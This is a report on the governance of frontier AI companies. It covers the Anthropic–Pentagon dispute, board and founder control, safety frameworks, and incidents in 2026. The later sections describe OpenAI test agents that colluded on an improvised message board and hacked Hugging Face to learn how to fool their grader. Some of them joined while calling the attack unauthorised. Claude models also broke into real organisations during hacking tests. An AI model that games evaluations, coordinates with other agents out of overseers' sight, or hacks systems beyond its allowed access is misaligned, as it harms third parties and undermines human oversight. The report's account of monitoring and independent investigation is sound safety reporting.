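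Most of today's AI leaders ranked low in The Economist's comparison of them with tycoons, and they are also easy for a government to coerce. Altman and Amodei rent most of their computing power, one Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all the advanced chips, and a data centre is a huge building that stops working without electricity. A company planning to defy its government would need to solve all these problems in secret.

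Musk is a partial exception because his companies own more of what they use. In September 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink satellite coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Ukraine had no network that could replace Starlink, so his decision was final. That is a lot of power for one businessman in a war, but it is very far from the power to govern a country.

The comparison with the old tycoons may also stop being reassuring. Ford and Rockefeller needed thousands of workers, who could strike. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population. If AI did most of the work, ordinary people would lose that leverage, and a very rich person might control government policy without anything that looked like a coup.

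### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested how much power an AI company has against a government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

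"Lawful" was therefore not enough for him. In his January essay he gave the example of a government recording every conversation in public places. This would probably not violate the US Constitution, and the government could use AI to assess each citizen's loyalty from the recordings.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

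Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

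More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". This resembles the argument about secret loyalty, but here a government was using it against a supplier.

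Anthropic produced undisputed evidence that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what people ask it. Its two restrictions existed only in the contract, so it could not enforce them by technical means either. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

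Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. In August she ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon instead, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with the Pentagon during a war. On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit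 Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before.

### Who had the upper hand?

The government had more power than Anthropic in their dispute. In one afternoon, Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency and military contractor to stop working with Anthropic, one of the world's most advanced AI companies. Anthropic could say no to the Pentagon, but it could not keep the Pentagon from getting AI, because OpenAI was willing to supply it. Anthropic also needed a court to protect it from the worst of the punishment.

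The government's power had limits too. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Officials who want the best AI have only a few companies to choose from. The dispute had not ruined Anthropic, which by September was preparing its huge share sale.

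A serious democratic argument supports the Pentagon's position. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, said a company could not expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war. Nobody elected Amodei, and people who admire his two restrictions might feel differently about ones chosen by Musk.

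But "veto" overstates what Anthropic had. The company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it was refusing to take part, much as a soldier or an official might. Its two restrictions also covered some of the tools most useful to a leader who wanted to stay in power illegally. On this evidence, a government taking over a company's systems is a more realistic danger than a company overpowering its government.

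### Four safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend several protections, and companies have adopted parts of them.

**Requiring several people to approve sensitive decisions** would stop one person from secretly changing a model or using it without the normal limits. Since 2025, Anthropic has required two people to authorise access to its model weights, mainly to prevent theft. xAI tightened its rules after its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. The company said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and promised that staff would no longer be able to change them without review. Rules like these work much better against a rogue employee than against a chief executive, since the people who would have to object work for him.

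**Auditing what models are trained to favour** is still mostly a research project. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This suggests that outside auditors need far more access than a customer has, which is a good reason to embed evaluators in the companies. It doesn't show that such evaluators would catch a loyalty that an expert had tried hard to hide.

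Some bias towards an owner is easy to spot. In July 2025 users noticed from Grok 4's visible searches that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI then changed the model's instructions. A model's loyalty to its owner would be much harder to find if it appeared only in rare circumstances.

Companies have gone furthest in **publishing rules for how models should behave**. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic has what it calls a constitution, which Amodei describes as "values and principles" that the model keeps in mind during training (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Much like Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic argues that past power grabs needed many people's help, and that AI should be able to refuse as those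 people could.

Published rules let outsiders notice when a model breaks them, but they don't prove that the training worked. Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit its constitution, and a company that writes rules for one model can train another without them.

**Giving more people access to the best models** would keep a small group from having them to itself. It would also make misuse harder to prevent, so Davidson and colleagues favour sharing dangerous abilities with several independent groups instead of everyone. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos in April 2026. It briefed officials at several agencies before any outside release, then made the model available for defensive cybersecurity work. Outsiders therefore knew what Mythos could do, but Anthropic still decided who could use it.

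Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not spread to all of them. The Pentagon has several suppliers, but in January Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". A leader who wanted to misuse these systems would therefore face no stricter terms from one supplier than from another.

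## Who inside these companies could stop a dangerous project?

At all five leading developers, or the companies that own them, a board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. This power does little to constrain Elon Musk at SpaceX or Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, because each has enough votes to replace the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have each set up a separate body to choose directors with the public in mind. Only OpenAI's board has dismissed its current chief executive, and he returned within five days.

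### Who holds the votes

Most listed companies give each share one vote, so whoever owns most of the shares can replace the board. Many technology founders keep a special class of share with extra votes, which lets them sell most of their company and still control it.

| Company | Stock market | Who controls the votes | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed June 2026 | Musk, with about 79% before the listing | In practice, nobody |
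| Meta | Listed 2012 | Zuckerberg, with about 61% | In practice, nobody |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Listed 2004 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 52% between them | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Anthropic | Listed November 2026 | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% on most matters | The board, most of which a trust nominates |
| OpenAI | Not listed | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director | The board |

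The figures for Alphabet and Meta come from their 2025 filings, and Musk's figure comes from older SpaceX filings with the US communications regulator. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It had valued itself at $1.25 trillion in February, so new investors probably bought no more than about 6% of the company, far too little to end Musk's majority.

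xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. It gave up that status the next year. At Meta, outside shareholders regularly propose giving every share one vote, and Zuckerberg votes the proposal down.

At Google, Sundar Pichai could dismiss Demis Hassabis, the board could dismiss Pichai, and Page and Brin could replace the board, but only together, because neither has a majority of the votes alone. Any of them could overrule Hassabis to stop a project, but he has much less power to stop one they want. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have made them more independent of Google, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

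### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on why this legal form matters. When Musk offered a very high price for Twitter in 2022, its directors had a duty to accept, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken his suitability into account.

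Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue Anthropic for neglecting this purpose, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million. The listing has made a lawsuit much easier to bring, because 2% of a company worth $2 trillion would be $40 billion.

Anthropic's main safeguard is supposed to be its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose directors but gain nothing if the share price rises. In October, one of the trust's five seats was empty. The other four belonged to Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, since none of them is known for work on alignment.

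*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says that before the listing, the trust could elect four of the seven directors, though one of those seats was vacant. Anthropic's prospectus still says that the trust "generally has the authority" to choose a majority, but Ortutay reports that the trustees now elect only three directors directly. They also nominate a seventh, who could break a tie, but they need the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the trustees wanted to remove Dario Amodei, they might therefore need the founders to approve the director who casts the deciding vote.

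Other shareholders elect the remaining three directors, and the founders have a majority of those votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Anthropic created a single share for them that carries 50.1% of the votes. The company's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The seven co-founders decide together how to use the share, and if most of them can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Amodei has less personal control than Musk or Zuckerberg because he needs several co-founders to side with him.

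The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the arrangement for 90 days. Mowshowitz concludes that until then, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders can't check exactly how, because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. The new structure protects founders from impatient investors, whether those founders are cautious or reckless.

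### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus must list the risks that could lose investors money. Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also says that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The list of risks is 93 pages long, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives its length as 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used in 2012.

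Lawyers put almost everything in these lists, because a company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue over it. So Anthropic's warning of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe than their private emails or their staff's posts. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions extinction only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business difficulties. Recursive self-improvement is the process many of Anthropic's staff fear most, but by his reading, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves it.

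*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. That is slightly overstated, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms though it expected to lose a great deal of money by doing so. It did not yet have public shareholders, however.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

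In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. The six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

Sutskever and the outside directors no longer trusted Altman. Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Toner later said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

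On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did.

Staff were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Investors spent the weekend pressing for his return. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. The company was also willing to hire their colleagues.

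More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the board resigned. Sutskever was among them, and said he deeply regretted what he had done. The board had also asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but the companies did not merge. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

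OpenAI's board had all the legal power it needed. But most of the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and in technology Microsoft already had a licence to use. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner reportedly answered that this could be consistent with the company's mission. But a collapse would probably have moved the work to Microsoft instead of ending it.

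The episode tested whether a board can remove a popular chief executive more than whether it can stop a dangerous project. The directors never claimed that a particular model was dangerous. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded in 2024 that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Directors who could show staff a specific danger might get much more support. But they would face the same pressures, and so would directors at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google hold shares without votes but supply much of the compute.

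### What OpenAI rebuilt

Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024. The company later created a safety and security committee and put Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge of it. Its early members included D'Angelo, according to The Decoder.

The committee's powers became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what it promised in return:

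- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- Kolter's committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up its power to appoint directors.

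The rule on safety decisions is stricter than anything in ordinary public benefit law, which only requires directors to balance profit against the company's purpose. California can also take disputes over the agreement to court.

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for two model delays and had caused others by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that monitors the agreement. Outsiders don't know which models he meant or what worried the committee. Delaying a release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so directors are more likely to do it, and staff have little reason to revolt.

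It is less clear whether the committee could stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally. The agreement expressly mentions halting releases and promises the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, but OpenAI has not published its definition of those actions. This matters because a misaligned model could escape control before release.

The Foundation is also not very independent of the company it oversees. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical account, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, don't also sit on the company's board. Christiano published his warning about loss of control when he joined in September. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are major OpenAI customers. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion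 at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A decision that hurt the company would therefore also cost the Foundation money.

Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members all have other jobs. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though it has the power to halt a release.

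OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Critics want the company to confirm that the Foundation and the committee would keep their powers afterwards.

### The promise to stop

Boards usually act only when someone brings them a problem. A safety framework is meant to specify in advance what result would make a company stop. The frameworks of the five leading developers differ most in how firmly they commit each company to stopping.

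| Framework | What triggers a halt | Who decides | If rivals go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Leaders think Anthropic is ahead and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The promise to delay no longer applies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "critical" capability without suitable safeguards | Company leaders, whom the safety committee can overrule | OpenAI may lower its requirements |
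| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A critical capability level; release then waits for an approved safety case | Internal safety councils | Google may not adopt all the safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk | Senior leaders | Meta's model may no longer count as unique |
| xAI, August 2025 | No fixed trigger for halting training | Not specified | No waiver needed |

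Anthropic has loosened its promise the most. In 2023 it said it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Jared Kaplan argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. Anthropic instead promised regular public reports on risk and more outside review. It now has the highest-scoring public model, by three points, so it arguably meets half of the new condition for a delay. But its own leaders decide whether that lead counts. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

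Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025 by requiring a safety case for some large internal uses of a model as well as for releases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Under xAI's rules, a model can be released only if it lies in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. xAI says it "may" shut a system down in an emergency.

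OpenAI's clause affected a real project in August 2026, when the company thought its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical level in hacking and paused some training and testing. The framework contained no safeguards for that level because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached it, so staff had to work them out during the pause. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after it announced the new measures.

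California's law has given companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with that law and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical capability, and mostly covers models released to the public. The fine is also tiny for a company like Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $1 million about every twelve minutes.

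### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It supports each score with reasons and quotations from the framework, and suggests improvements. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

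A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could triple their scores by copying each other. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company with all the best governance practices would score 75% in that area, but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audits, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause but didn't make clear who could order or veto one.

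The scores measure companies' written promises, not whether they keep them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective, and they published the scores before Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies more broadly. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. None got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

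### What employees can do

OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in 2023, so a large enough group of employees could presumably stop a project too. Google employees did something similar in 2018, when about 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

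Maven was a small contract, and a company would fight much harder to keep its next frontier model. OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, but stopping a model would probably lower the value of their shares. And as AI does more of the research, companies will need fewer people who are willing to do it.

A single employee who refuses to work on a dangerous project has little protection, because an American employer can usually dismiss someone for turning down lawful work. Resigning can be expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused anyway, although he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news website Vox reported on the agreements, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from them.

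California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

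SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors don't qualify, and an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not either. The law also doesn't protect going to the press or posting online. Jacob Coxon trained models and published his warning on X, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected him even if he had still worked at Anthropic.

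A protected report doesn't stop a project by itself. Under SB 53 the attorney general can seek fines but can't order a company to halt training. He has more power over OpenAI, because he can ask a court to enforce the 2025 agreement, but he would need to know that something was wrong.

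## What have the companies done when their own systems proved dangerous?

In 2026 several developers had to deal with dangerous models in practice. Anthropic kept one from the public because it was so good at hacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had got past other organisations' security. Criminals and spies also misused models that the companies were selling. The developers were fairly open about what they found, but they were slow to notice the accidents, and they decided for themselves how much outsiders could check.

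### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in video software, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it.

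Anthropic let 11 partners use the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. It wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model.

The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when Anthropic added about 150 more organisations to the project, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The project is still small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers that Anthropic thinks will need such tools. Checking and fixing flaws had also become slower than finding them.

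Despite the restriction, a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, but it still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg broke the story. If Anthropic couldn't keep hobbyists out, it would presumably struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

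OpenAI caught up within weeks. Britain's AISI found that its GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company, though the network had no active defences. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted on 13 May that anyone could use GPT-5.5. So the defenders' head start lasted at most about five weeks, although OpenAI's safeguards made its model less useful to an attacker than an unrestricted Mythos would have been.

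On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. By 12 June it was selling Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, to the general public. That release is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. Anthropic also said that perfect protection was probably impossible, so the most likely explanation is that it settled for making misuse difficult and easy to detect.

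The US government seemed to disagree with the release. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had seen a way around Fable's safeguards, but objected that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that GPT-5.5 could also find. It said that before the launch, American and British officials and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a method that worked broadly.

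The government later lifted the controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security and biology researchers can now apply for Mythos, while the public gets Fable, the same model with safeguards on.

Anthropic handled Mythos better than any developer handled the accidents that followed. It recognised the danger before release, told officials and the public, and let outsiders test the model. But its restraint lost much of its value when another company released a similar model.

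### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a very difficult test of hacking ability. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment. About 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

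No person told the agents to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of it to tasks that may have been impossible. Agents that could not solve a task looked for ways to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents worked out within hours how to produce the answers. But they expected an automatic marker to check whether they had got the answers honestly, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the marker worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the marker did not check this. The agents also broke into another company, which did not improve their score.

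The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of jobs, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some wrote that the attack was unauthorised but joined anyway. In one case, another agent had first "authorised" it. A few refused. During the main attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

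| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test; they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
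| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI moved quickly at the end, going public a day after making the connection when it could have spent weeks consulting lawyers. Its earlier response was poor. Some staff knew about the message board, but the leaders who handled the 5 July break-in did not realize that it existed or why it mattered, so they repaired the damaged system and restarted the tests. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

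OpenAI uses AI monitors to read agents' written reasoning and flag bad behaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since required such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also restricted access to the research model responsible for most of the attack and paused part of its training programme. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the reports came out.

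Hugging Face and others had to press OpenAI for details. Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the announcement. OpenAI's technical report took five weeks. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that the report omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's own report contained much more of the underlying evidence.

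### What the investigators were allowed to ask

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. They took no payment. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and talked at length to nine researchers. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

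OpenAI said in July that the agents broke in to steal test solutions, but the investigators found that fooling the marker was the more important motive. They also put the number of attackers at 700. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company confirmed theirs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

But they worked within limits that OpenAI had agreed with them in advance. The investigation did not cover:

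- why the safeguards failed and how far the break-in went
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were any good

Almost all the investigators' data came from 7–13 July, although agents had used message boards since May and kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it cut some context about how that model was trained and used. The investigators had the right to tell readers if important material was missing, and they said OpenAI had made no other cuts that mattered to their conclusions.

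OpenAI could choose which questions the investigators asked, and its agreement left out those that outsiders would need answered to know whether the same thing might happen again. An airline has no such control over American crash investigators. The investigators still called the exercise an excellent precedent, which is fair because few companies have ever let outsiders read such records.

There was also too much text for a small team to read in six days, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. Sol was one of the two models in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and too readily adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule that out.

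Later evidence about OpenAI's repairs is not very encouraging. In September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, the company's next major model, was more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. The simulations tested the model's tendencies, not OpenAI's new containment, which may be much better.

### Anthropic, Meta and the Medicare portal

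Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. It went through more than 141,000 runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The incidents happened between April and July. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three victims hadn't noticed the break-ins.

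Human error played a larger part in these cases than in OpenAI's. Someone had set up the tests wrongly and left the models connected to the internet. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to attack a fictional company but attacked a real one with the same name, reaching login details and a database. A newer research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, according to Outlook Business. Anthropic called this encouraging but not conclusive, which seems right for a single case.

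Anthropic says it stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review started, and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Anthropic was about as fast as OpenAI, but it had missed at least one break-in for months and might have missed it for longer if OpenAI's trouble hadn't given it a reason to look. Anthropic also paused some training and reorganised, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written database entry.

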